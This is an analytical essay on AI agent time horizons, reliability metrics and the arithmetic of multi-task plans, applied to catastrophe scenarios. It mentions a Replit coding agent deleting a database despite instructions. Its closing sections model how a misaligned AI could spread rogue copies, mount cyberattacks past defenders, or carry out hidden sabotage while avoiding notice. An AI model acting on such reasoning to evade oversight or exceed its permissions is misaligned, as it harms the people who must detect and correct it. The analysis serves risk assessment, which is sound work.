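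The choice of model therefore changes the result about fourfold. If the in-house horizons are the same in both comparisons, the matched estimates are six to seven hours. METR's results support that lower figure. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, METR's shared ratio puts its 80 percent horizon at about eight hours, or 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. So we can get a ratio of 30 or 40 without converting one index into another, but a ratio above 100 requires that conversion.

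Most of the difference is already present at 50 percent success, where OpenAI's in-house horizon of about two and a half hours is a sixteenth of 40 hours. Agents being less reliable on real work than on benchmarks explains at most the remaining factor of two or three. That factor disappears if the in-house 80 percent horizon is close to half an hour, as METR's slope implies. Real work seems to shorten the horizon at every success rate, without clearly widening the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons.

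Naam also found that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted. The 50 percent horizon did not lag in this way between March and October. An 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes is also hard to track, because on METR's tasks it would fall in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. If OpenAI's tasks have a similar flat stretch, a small improvement could lengthen the horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and cut Naam's ratio from 33 to 13.

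Naam argues, with better support, that a long benchmark horizon does not mean agents can already run research by themselves. Google concluded in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that AI was automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but was not significantly accelerating the whole process. Anthropic has not published comparable success rates. Its nearest measure is the share of its research and development work that Claude leads under human supervision, which The Rundown AI put at 26 percent in August.

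### Differences in tasks and scoring

The two 50 percent horizons may be based on how long tasks take different kinds of people, so a sixteenfold difference between them does not necessarily mean that agents are 16 times worse at real work. METR's times are for people new to a project, who took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers to repair METR's own code. OpenAI uses an estimate of how long a human would take. If that human is one of its own researchers, who already knows the code, a three-hour task at OpenAI might take a newcomer 15 hours or more. Familiarity with the code alone could explain most of the difference.

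The companies also define success differently from METR. METR's agents work alone, so each run ends in success or failure. A researcher watching an agent can step in early, and the task then doesn't count as unaided, even if the agent would have recovered. If over half of successes still involve some help, as in OpenAI's September report, an unaided success rate of 35 percent means an overall success rate above 70 percent.

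Critics of Naam's essay raised the problem of impossible tasks. A researcher may ask an agent to get an experiment working when the idea behind it is wrong and no one could succeed. If a tenth of all tasks were impossible, the measured 50 percent horizon on METR's shared slope would be too short by a factor of 1.3, and the 80 percent horizon by a factor of 2.3. If more than a fifth were impossible, no agent could have an 80 percent horizon.

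Real weaknesses in the agents probably explain some of the difference. In 2025 Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, argued that many short tasks depend on information an agent does not have. Answering an email about a job takes a person a few minutes, but an agent would need to know whether the recipient wants the job.

Clear instructions can make real work easier for agents. Cotra described agents that had written a web browser or a C compiler, projects that would take a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. Whether real work is harder for an agent than a benchmark task of the same length depends on how completely someone has specified the work and how easily the agent can check its progress.

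### Code that passes its tests but cannot be used

A benchmark can also overstate ability by counting work as successful when the people who would use it would reject it. METR (2025) tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken their maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed all of the maintainers' hidden tests in 38 percent of runs, roughly what we would expect from the agent's one-hour horizon.

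METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and found none that the projects could have accepted without more work. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests for the new code, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or typing problems. One of the four also had a fault in its main function that the maintainers' tests had missed.

METR estimated that the four submissions would take an average of 26 minutes to repair, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed for an average task. All four runs are failures if the code has to be usable immediately, but if a person can finish the work, the agent has saved perhaps two thirds of the effort.

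This was a very small study of a model that is now long out of date. None of the four submissions that passed was usable, but the true share of passing submissions that are usable could still be as high as about 50 percent. The two projects have unusually strict standards, and METR used a basic scaffold. METR thought agents might be improving as fast on documentation and code quality as on the core task, but from a lower starting point.

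Tasks that depend on judgement are harder to score because no simple test can replace the reviewer. Kinniment and colleagues included some in METR's November 2026 evaluation. Models failed to design a useful test of AI and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects this weakness to reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. This method has greatly improved models in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but it is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

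If agents never succeed at a kind of task, they have no horizon for it at any success rate, and we cannot predict from a trend in coding horizons when they will start to succeed. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI, was not surprised by the results and welcomed the move to more creative tests.

### Reliability apart from accuracy

Even a correct success rate leaves out how an agent fails. An agent that occasionally makes a formatting mistake is safer to use than one that occasionally deletes a database, as a coding assistant from the company Replit did despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to divide reliability into four parts, with 12 metrics in total:

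- *Consistency* is how similar an agent's results, steps and costs are when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness* is how much of its accuracy remains when tools fail, data arrive in a different format or someone rewords the instructions.
- *Predictability* is how well its stated confidence matches its success.
- *Safety* is how rarely it breaks rules, such as a ban on destructive actions, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

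The metric for consistent results is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. An agent with 50 percent accuracy scores 0 if it solves every task in half of its runs, and 1 if it always solves the same half of the tasks and never the others. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing accuracy under the changed conditions by normal accuracy, so an agent that falls from 80 to 72 percent scores 0.9.

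The overall reliability score averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averaging could hide rare disasters. An agent that does severe damage in one task out of 100 and follows every rule in the others has a safety score of 0.99. For comparison, the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

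Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Reliability improved little across models released over 24 months, and much more slowly than accuracy. Models from the leading companies had similar scores, so the problem was not specific to one developer.

Part of this result may come from the metrics, which partly depend on accuracy. An agent that always fails a task is perfectly consistent on it. If its successor solves the task half the time, accuracy on that task rises from 0 to 50 percent while consistency falls from 1 to 0. A model that is beginning to solve harder tasks can therefore look less reliable than one that cannot solve them at all. Predictability is biased the other way, since an agent that always gives its true average success rate as its confidence scores 0.75 if that rate is 50 percent and 0.91 if it is 90 percent.

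Slow progress in reliability is compatible with METR's finding that the 80 percent horizon has grown about as fast as the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon lengthens whenever an agent succeeds in more of its runs, even if the agent is no better at recognizing which tasks it will fail and no less likely to do damage when it fails.

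## From success on tasks to success of a whole plan

The success rates above are for single tasks. A large plan consists of many tasks, and its chance of success can be far lower or far higher than the agent's success rate on each one, depending mostly on what happens after a task fails.

### When every task has to succeed

Suppose a plan needs n tasks, the agent gets one attempt at each, and a single failure ruins the plan. The product rule for steps then applies to whole tasks. If the agent succeeds on each with probability p, independently of the others, the plan succeeds with probability P = p^n, and the success rate that each task needs is

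p = P^(1/n)

| Tasks in the plan | For a 10% chance overall | For a 50% chance overall | For a 90% chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.1% | 87.1% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 79.4% | 93.3% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 89.1% | 96.6% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

To have even odds of completing all of ten separate one-hour tasks, an agent needs a 93.3 percent chance of completing each one. With the slope that METR's models share, the 50 percent horizon is about 23 times the 93.3 percent horizon, so the agent needs a 50 percent horizon of about 23 hours. For 100 one-hour tasks, it needs about 370 hours. If every task had the same constant hazard, 50 percent horizons of 10 and 100 hours would be enough. The horizons are longer under the logistic curve because each new task might be one of the hard ones.

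The product p^n underestimates the chance that a whole plan succeeds if an agent's results on different tasks are positively correlated. An agent with an 80 percent success rate has an 11 percent chance of completing ten independent tasks in a row. If all ten depend on a single skill that the agent either has or lacks, the chance could be as high as 80 percent. In a retail benchmark cited by Khanal and colleagues, GPT-4o succeeded eight times in a row 25 percent of the time, compared with the 2 percent expected if the runs were independent. A plan made up of similar tasks is therefore more likely to succeed than the formula implies.

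Agents also recover from some of their errors. In *MASIF* (2026), a study of teams of agents, the agent that made an error repaired it almost at once in 20 percent of cases and worked around it in another 14 percent. Therefore, n should count only the tasks whose failure would stop the plan.

### Trying again

An agent can retry a failed task if it has a verifier, meaning any check that tells whether an attempt succeeded. If failures cost nothing but time and each attempt has the same independent chance p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

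1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with a 50 percent chance of success per attempt has a 99.2 percent chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts. At 10 percent per attempt, it needs 44 attempts to reach 99 percent. The agent can stop at its first success, so with no limit on attempts it makes 1/p of them on average, where p is the chance of success per attempt. That average is two attempts at 50 percent and ten at 10 percent.

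An agent that succeeds half the time and gets one attempt per task completes a ten-task plan about once in 1,000 tries. With up to four attempts per task, it completes the plan 52 percent of the time. With up to eight, it completes a hundred-task plan 68 percent of the time.

Retries cannot help with tasks that the agent always fails. If a third of tasks are like this, as they were for GPT-5 near its 50 percent horizon, retries cannot raise the success rate on a random task above two thirds. A plan that requires ten tasks drawn at random from this mix would then succeed at most 1.7 percent of the time. When the agent always fails a task, a different route to the same goal is more useful than another attempt. If each step has two routes, each with an independent one-in-three chance of being impossible for the agent, the limit for the ten-step plan rises to 31 percent. With three routes, it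 rises to 69 percent.

Checking also takes resources. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculated how many model calls an agent needs to complete n dependent steps with at most a probability δ of failing. Without checks, the agent must sample several answers at every step, and the number of calls grows in proportion to n log(n/δ). With a perfect check at each step, it grows in proportion to n. They also derived a formula for the best interval between checks. In tests on GPT-6 Astra, the interval it gave used the fewest resources overall, at every level of resources per check they tried.

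For example, suppose that 1 percent of steps fail, a check takes as much work as four steps, and a failed check sends the agent back to the previous checkpoint. An agent that checks after every step does about 5.1 steps of work for each step completed. Checking every 18 steps reduces this to 1.5, but with a check only every 100 steps it is 2.8, because the agent loses more work after each error.

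After some failures, an agent doesn't know whether its action took effect. If it sends a payment and gets an error message, the payment may still have gone through, in which case a retry would send it twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents are more reliable if they check what happened before they retry. This depends on the check being accurate, and outside systems can be slow to show a change.

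### Failures that end the plan

Other failures leave no chance to retry, for example because the agent has destroyed something it needs or because someone has noticed and shut it down. Let c be the probability that a failure is fatal to the whole plan. Each attempt then succeeds with probability p, ends the plan with probability (1 − p)c, or leaves the agent where it was. If it keeps trying until one of the first two happens, it eventually completes the task with probability

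p / (p + (1 − p)c)

The table shows the chance of completing a plan of 20 tasks, and the success rate per attempt that would give even odds.

| Chance that a failure is fatal | p = 50% | p = 80% | p = 99% | p needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0001% | 1.2% | 82% | 96.6% |
| 10% | 15% | 61% | 98% | 74% |
| 1% | 82% | 95% | 99.8% | 22% |

An agent with a 50 percent success rate fails about 20 times on the way to 20 successes. If each failure has a 10 percent chance of ending the plan, the agent is unlikely to complete it. At 80 percent the agent fails only about five times, and at 99 percent it will probably not fail at all.

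The odds of eventually completing a task are the odds of success on a single attempt divided by c, the probability that a failure ends the plan. Making failures ten times less likely to end the plan therefore helps as much as multiplying the agent's odds of success on each attempt by ten. An agent that succeeds half the time and loses the plan after one failure in 100 does about as well as an agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time but loses the plan after any failure.

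The same formula applies to a verifier that misses some failures, if an undetected error ruins the plan. If the verifier misses 10 percent of failures, an agent with a 50 percent success rate gets a correct result 91 percent of the time, however often it retries. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) points out that the verifier may share the agent's blind spots, especially if both use the same model. In the paper's model, a verifier that normally catches 90 percent of failures catches only 45 percent if half of them have a cause that also affects the verifier. The agent's final success rate then drops from 91 to 65 percent.

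These figures assume that p is the same for every task. If the tasks instead split into thirds like GPT-5's, the agent always solves one third, never solves another, and solves the mixed third, we assume, half the time. Its average success rate is still 50 percent, but with c at 10 percent, its chance of completing 20 random tasks falls from 15 percent to about 0.01 percent.

### Voting on a million steps

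If an agent has no verifier, it can answer the same question several times and take the most common answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier tests had found that leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, which requires at most 63 moves, but almost never with many more disks.

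Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER that makes a separate call to a language model for every move. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before it answers. Each call received a strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the new position. MAKER kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead of all the others. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and, in the worst case, all wrong answers agree, the right answer wins with probability

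1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The next table uses this formula to find the lead that gives a 90 percent chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

| Accuracy of one answer | Lead needed (k) | Average answers per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99.9 percent accuracy, increasing the lead by one vote is enough for a plan a thousand times as long.

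MAKER needed a lead of three votes and completed the puzzle without a wrong move. Nearly all moves took only a few votes, although one took 18 rounds. MAKER also threw out any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The error rate was about one in 1,000 for short answers but about one in ten for answers over 700 tokens. Long answers were too rare to affect the overall error rate much, but discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

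Voting needs small steps because the votes have to match. If each call handles m moves and each move is right with probability p, the whole call is right with probability p^m, and the cost of reaching a given reliability grows roughly in proportion to p^(−m). At 99 percent accuracy per move, giving each call 1,000 moves instead of one would make the whole task more than 10,000 times as expensive.

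MAKER's result is weak evidence about time horizons. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Every step had one right answer, which depended on a short description of the current position. The puzzle is also a short task in human time, because a programmer would need only a few minutes to write code that solves it. In a smaller experiment, agents also had to decide how to split up a problem. They multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with about 95 percent success. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important problems can be divided into such small steps.

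### When splitting helps

Splitting a task can help even without voting, because each new agent starts by reading a short summary instead of the whole history. However, the previous agent's summary may leave out something important. Anchan and Sen modelled this with an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. In their illustration, a single agent's failure rate per transaction rises from about 1 percent at the start to 5 percent at the 22nd transaction and 19 percent at the hundredth, while each handover to a fresh agent adds a risk of about 2 percent.

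With these numbers, a single agent has a 0.002 percent chance of completing 100 transactions without an error. Handing over after every transaction raises the chance to 5 percent, and handing over after every five raises it to 16 percent. Handovers help here because a longer history makes the agent less accurate. Without that effect, they would only add risk. Splitting the plan can therefore greatly improve a very small chance of success, but making the plan reliable also requires some form of error correction.

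Anchan and Sen then tested the model on a real ledger task. They measured how fast a single agent's accuracy declined and how much each handover reduced performance. From these, they predicted that splitting the task among agents that each handled five steps would work better than using a single agent on tasks of more than about ten steps. The split system did better at all three lengths tested (20, 50 and 100 steps), and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They tested only one task with one AI model, and no lengths close to the predicted crossover.

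### When attempts share mistakes

Voting fails if most attempts make the same mistake. *Odds Law* (2026) restates Condorcet's jury theorem for AI agents. As independent votes are added in a choice between two answers, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if each vote is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. A verifier does not need most attempts to be right. With enough retries, it can find a right answer that appears once in ten attempts, which a majority vote would discard if the wrong answers agreed.

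*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which combines splitting and voting for business tasks, has to assume that agents' errors are independent, that each agent errs less than half the time, and that agents that err don't all give the same wrong answer. The independence assumption is often false. Anchan and Sen give the example of a step that fails 5.5 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.12 between attempts. If the correlation comes from an occasional problem that affects every attempt at once, voting can't bring the failure rate below 0.7 percent. Other kinds of dependence with the same correlation could leave it as high as 3.1 percent. A plan with 100 such steps would succeed about half the time at a 0.7 percent failure rate, but only 4 percent of the time at 3.1 percent.

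A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows how little extra votes can add. The variance of the average of N votes is

p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

where ρ is the correlation between votes. At a correlation of 0.12, even an unlimited number of votes varies as much as about eight independent ones.

Using different models doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right, so a perfect verifier choosing among the models' answers would have beaten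 both.

Checking answers with a different method can catch errors that more votes cannot. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) collected eight extra answers to each question and replaced the original majority answer if enough of them agreed on another. When the extra answers came from more reasoning by the same model, the replacements corrected few mistakes. Running programs produced extra answers without repeating the model's reasoning. When at least six of those eight answers had to agree, the replacements corrected a modest 2.6 wrong answers per 100 questions and made no right answers wrong.

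MAKER's errors were unusually independent. In two sets of answers to the same 10,000 sampled moves, GPT-4.1-mini got no move wrong in both. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) explains in theory why splitting combined with cross-checking can bring errors close to zero, but it covers agents that fail to answer, not agents that are confidently wrong. A plan that depends on judgement is more likely to involve confident errors, and several copies of one model may agree on the same bad decision.

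### The success rate a plan needs

For plans of about ten tasks or more, the formulas for chains and fatal failures combine into a simple rule. A plan has about even odds when

p / (1 − p) ≈ 1.44 · c · n

The required success rate therefore depends on the number of tasks n multiplied by the chance c that a failure is fatal. A failure also counts as fatal if nobody detects it before the plan depends on the result.

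| Success rate needed per attempt | c × n | Example of a plan with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 70 tasks, 1% of failures fatal |
| 80% | 2.8 | 28 tasks, 10% of failures fatal |
| 90% | 6.2 | 62 tasks, 10% of failures fatal |
| 99% | 69 | 69 tasks, every failure fatal |

The 99 percent horizon is right only for a long plan in which almost any failure is fatal or goes unnoticed. The 50 percent horizon, or one for an even lower success rate, may be enough for a plan of the same length if it has good checks and its failures do little harm.

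Shared causes of failure complicate this rule, because they make a run of similar tasks more likely to all succeed but make retries and votes less useful. Tasks that are impossible for the agent also limit the plan's chance of success. If 5 percent of tasks are impossible and the plan has no way around them, 20 random tasks have at most a 36 percent chance of all succeeding, even with perfect checks and unlimited retries. An agent's average success rate, and so its time horizon, cannot show what that limit is.

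### Plans that will probably fail

The standard so far has been even odds of success, which is right for predicting whether a plan will probably work. Someone assessing the risk of a catastrophe should worry well before the odds are even, since a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is already very serious. In the 20-task plan with c at 10 percent, an agent needs a 74 percent success rate per attempt to have even odds of completing the plan, but only 45 percent to have a 10 percent chance. The 50 percent horizon would therefore be too lenient for predicting that this plan will work, but slightly too strict for deciding when to worry about it.

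For a plan that amounts to a single long task, the assessor would look at the 10 percent horizon, which is longer than the 50 percent horizon. On a logistic curve, the ratio of the 10 percent horizon to the 50 percent horizon equals the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 90 percent horizon. This ratio is nine with a slope of 1, and about 14 with the slope METR's models share. Other curves put the 10 percent horizon closer to the 50 percent horizon, as the table shows for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, or one work week.

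| Success curve | 10% horizon divided by 50% horizon | 10% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.3 | 3.3 weeks |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 7.4 | 7.4 weeks |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 9 | 9 weeks |
| Logistic, METR's shared slope | 14 | 14 weeks |

Like the 99 percent horizon, these figures are extrapolations, but for a different reason. A few dozen tasks would be enough for a rough estimate of a 10 percent success rate, but each task would take a person weeks or months. An agent that averages 10 percent could still be almost certain to complete a particular dangerous task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

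The risk also depends on whether an AI attempts the plan at all. If it has a 5 percent chance of making one attempt, and that attempt has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, the overall risk is 0.5 percent. An AI that expects to fail might wait for better odds, and a failed attempt might warn people in time to prevent the next. But many copies of a model may run at once. If seven independent attempts each have a 10 percent chance of success, there is a 52 percent chance that at least one succeeds, although copies of the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes.

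## Which success rate each catastrophe scenario demands

A catastrophe scenario describes how a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, could cause very large harm. No single time horizon suits all four scenarios in the table, because they differ too much in how many tasks they contain and in how likely a failure is to end the whole plan. The last column is a rough judgement.

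| Scenario | Can the AI see failures and retry? | What a failure costs the AI | Success rate to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway automation of AI research | Usually | Time and computing power | 50% or lower |
| Self-sustaining copies | Yes when starting a copy, but upkeep has deadlines | One copy, or all of them if people find a shared weakness | 50% or lower for copying, 80 to 99% for upkeep |
| Large cyberattacks | Usually, until defenders react | Little without defenders, the whole attack with them | 50% or lower for any of many targets, 80 to 95% for one defended target |
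| Hidden sabotage or a seizure of power | Seldom | Possibly everything | 99% or higher if exposure ends the plan |

### Runaway automation of AI research

In this scenario, AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI, each generation speeds up the next, and people run out of time to notice and correct misaligned goals. The tasks are ordinary work at an AI company, such as writing code, running experiments, monitoring training runs and deciding what to try next. Most failures do little harm and are easy to see. A faulty program crashes or fails its tests, and a useless training method produces a small model that is no better than before. Researchers expect most ideas to fail, so they don't shut an AI down over a disappointing experiment.

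Agents can therefore be useful at very low success rates. Suppose a task takes a researcher H hours and checking an agent's attempt takes v hours. If the agent tries once, with success rate p, and the researcher does the work after a failure, the researcher spends v + (1 − p)H hours on average. Delegating saves time whenever

p > v / H

If a task takes a researcher four hours and checking the agent's result takes 15 minutes, the agent saves time on average at any success rate above about 6 percent. At 50 percent, the researcher spends an average of 2 hours 15 minutes if they do the task themselves after one failed attempt, or 30 minutes if the agent can keep trying and its attempts are independent. At 99 percent, the average would be between 15 and 17 minutes. The 50 percent agent therefore provides about half of that saving with one attempt and about nine tenths with repeated attempts. These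 figures leave out the cost of running the agent and assume that the researcher can recognize a good result.

The best evidence that large effects arrive before high reliability is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

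Yet METR also found that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. In the same month, agents at OpenAI finished fewer than half of their two- to four-hour tasks unaided. If Anthropic's agents were about as reliable, they often failed but still gave its researchers a large speedup, because people chose the tasks and threw away the bad results.

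The size of the speedup is uncertain. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR measured growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

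Doubling the pace of AI progress may require researchers to work much more than twice as fast, though it is not yet a runaway process. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's figure. AI capabilities depend on both algorithms and the computing power used for training, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments is fixed, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise four- to ninefold. Cotra raised the estimate to about tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12-fold.

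Thomas Kwa (2026) reached a lower figure with a different method. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. His figure is a lower limit for an earlier period, so it does not contradict Cotra's, but the two together leave a very wide range.

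Whether the process keeps accelerating depends on what happens when labour grows but computing power does not. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power cancels almost any gain in labour, but not the possibility of a shortage later. Davidson also notes that some algorithms may work only at very large scale. An AI could test few of those, so its success rate on each test would matter more. A failed large training run would not end the research, though, so the 50 percent horizon, or one for a lower success rate, is the right one for judging when AI starts to change the pace of research. To continue the research without people, the AI would also need the judgement they now supply,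 which coding horizons do not measure.

### Self-sustaining copies outside human control

In this scenario, an AI runs copies of itself that its developers do not control. It has to find somewhere to run them, keep them supplied with computing power and replace any that people shut down. Starting a copy requires a very different success rate from keeping one running.

An AI that can make many attempts to start a copy of itself can spread even if most of them fail. Let R be the average number of new copies that each copy starts before it stops running. The population can grow only if R is above 1, so a copy that has time for 20 attempts needs a success rate of just over 5 percent. If copies start and stop independently at constant rates, the chance that a single copy and all its descendants die out is 1/R. When R is 1.5, that chance is 67 percent for a population that starts with one copy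 and less than 2 percent for one that starts with ten.

Upkeep leaves less room for failure because a missed deadline can end a copy. Suppose a copy must complete one essential task every week. With one attempt each week, it needs a 98.7 percent success rate to have even odds of lasting a year. If it has time for three independent attempts before each deadline, 76 percent per attempt is enough. The relevant horizon could therefore be the 80 percent or the 99 percent one, depending on how much time the AI has to notice and repair a problem.

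Having many copies protects the AI against any one copy's mistakes. It helps much less if people learn to recognize the copies, which all use the same model and probably similar methods, because one careless copy could then expose the rest.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined the related danger of rogue deployments, in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. According to an automated summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents at the time could plausibly start minimal rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. We would expect this if starting a rogue deployment takes a lower success rate than keeping it going.

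The study is only partial evidence about copies in the outside world. An agent inside an AI company is already near large amounts of computing power, while a copy elsewhere would have to get its own. But the company can monitor its own computers more closely than anyone can monitor the whole internet. The agents METR studied are also several generations old, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completes much longer tasks, so a judgement from March that agents could not sustain a rogue deployment is weak evidence about what they can do in December.

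### Large cyberattacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. The newest, Zero Energy, took five months to build and follows many of the recommended practices for defending a company network. Earlier ranges included a weak route for models to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having no deliberately planted route.

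Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

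Twelve successes in 12 runs show, with 95 percent confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78 percent of the time on this network under these conditions. They do not show 99 percent reliability, and they are weak evidence about other networks. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had planned.

Results on a wider range of targets are lower. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, measured how often these models find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63 percent on easy challenges, 30 percent on medium ones and 39 percent on hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved none in the hardest group, which Irregular calls Elite. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which is another sign that human ratings of difficulty are a rough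 guide to how difficult a task is for an AI.

The success rate an attacker needs depends on whether any target will do. An attacker with a 39 percent chance against each of ten organizations would break into about four of them on average. If the attack required breaking into all ten, and the results were independent, it would have a 0.008 percent chance of success. A campaign can therefore do great damage at a low success rate by hitting whatever is vulnerable, but a plan that depends on one particular system needs a much higher rate.

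Defenders raise the required success rate because a failed step can lead them to stop the attack. Zero Energy had no active defenders, and AISI has said that its earlier ranges also lacked defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts, so an AI could fail there any number of times. The next table shows how defenders change the required rate for an attack with 32 steps, the number in The Last Ones, an earlier and easier AISI range. It assumes that all steps are equally difficult and that the AI retries until it succeeds or defenders stop it.

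| Chance that a failed attempt ends the attack | Success rate needed per attempt for even odds |
|---|---|
| 0% | Any rate above zero |
| 1% | 31% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 96% |

Good defenders can also notice steps that succeed. If each successful step has a 2 percent chance of giving the attacker away, even an AI that never fails a step has only a 52 percent chance of completing all 32 undetected. Time horizons don't measure this risk, because METR's tasks do not require an agent to stay hidden. Speed helps the attacker, since defenders who need a day to respond will be too late to stop a five-hour attack.

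Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, finishing all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. AISI found that it completed 22 steps on average. This already showed that an attack was feasible for someone who could try several times, but a forecaster waiting for an 80 percent success rate would have counted it as a failure. The lower success rate was the right standard for an undefended network, though seven failures in ten attempts would probably have mattered a great deal against active defenders.

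### Hidden sabotage or a seizure of power

In hidden sabotage, an AI does harmful work while appearing to do its job, for example by weakening a safety test. A seizure of power is a coordinated attempt to permanently take control away from people. In both cases, the AI may have no safe way to check whether an action went unnoticed, so it cannot just retry until it succeeds. If people discover the plan, they can shut the AI down, search its earlier work and retrain it.

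If any exposure ends the plan, an AI needs a 98.6 percent chance of avoiding notice on each of 50 independent actions to have even odds of staying hidden. For 200 actions, it needs 99.65 percent on each. Using many copies makes this harder. If 1,000 copies each carry out one action and a single slip exposes them all, each needs a 99.93 percent chance of avoiding notice for the same even odds.

These are success rates for avoiding notice, and METR's 99 percent horizon is at best a proxy for them, because an agent could complete a task and leave obvious evidence, or fail in a way that looks like an honest mistake. Small acts of sabotage may need less reliability than the arithmetic suggests, because ordinary agents fail so often. Suppose reviewers compare failure rates in two periods to see whether an agent has begun to sabotage one task in 100. If the agent normally fails half its tasks, they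 need about 39,000 tasks from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 51 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. If it normally fails 1 percent, they need only about 2,300 from each period to detect a rise to 2 percent. Sabotage is therefore harder to hide when the agent is more reliable, unless reviewers can tell it from an honest error by reading the work.

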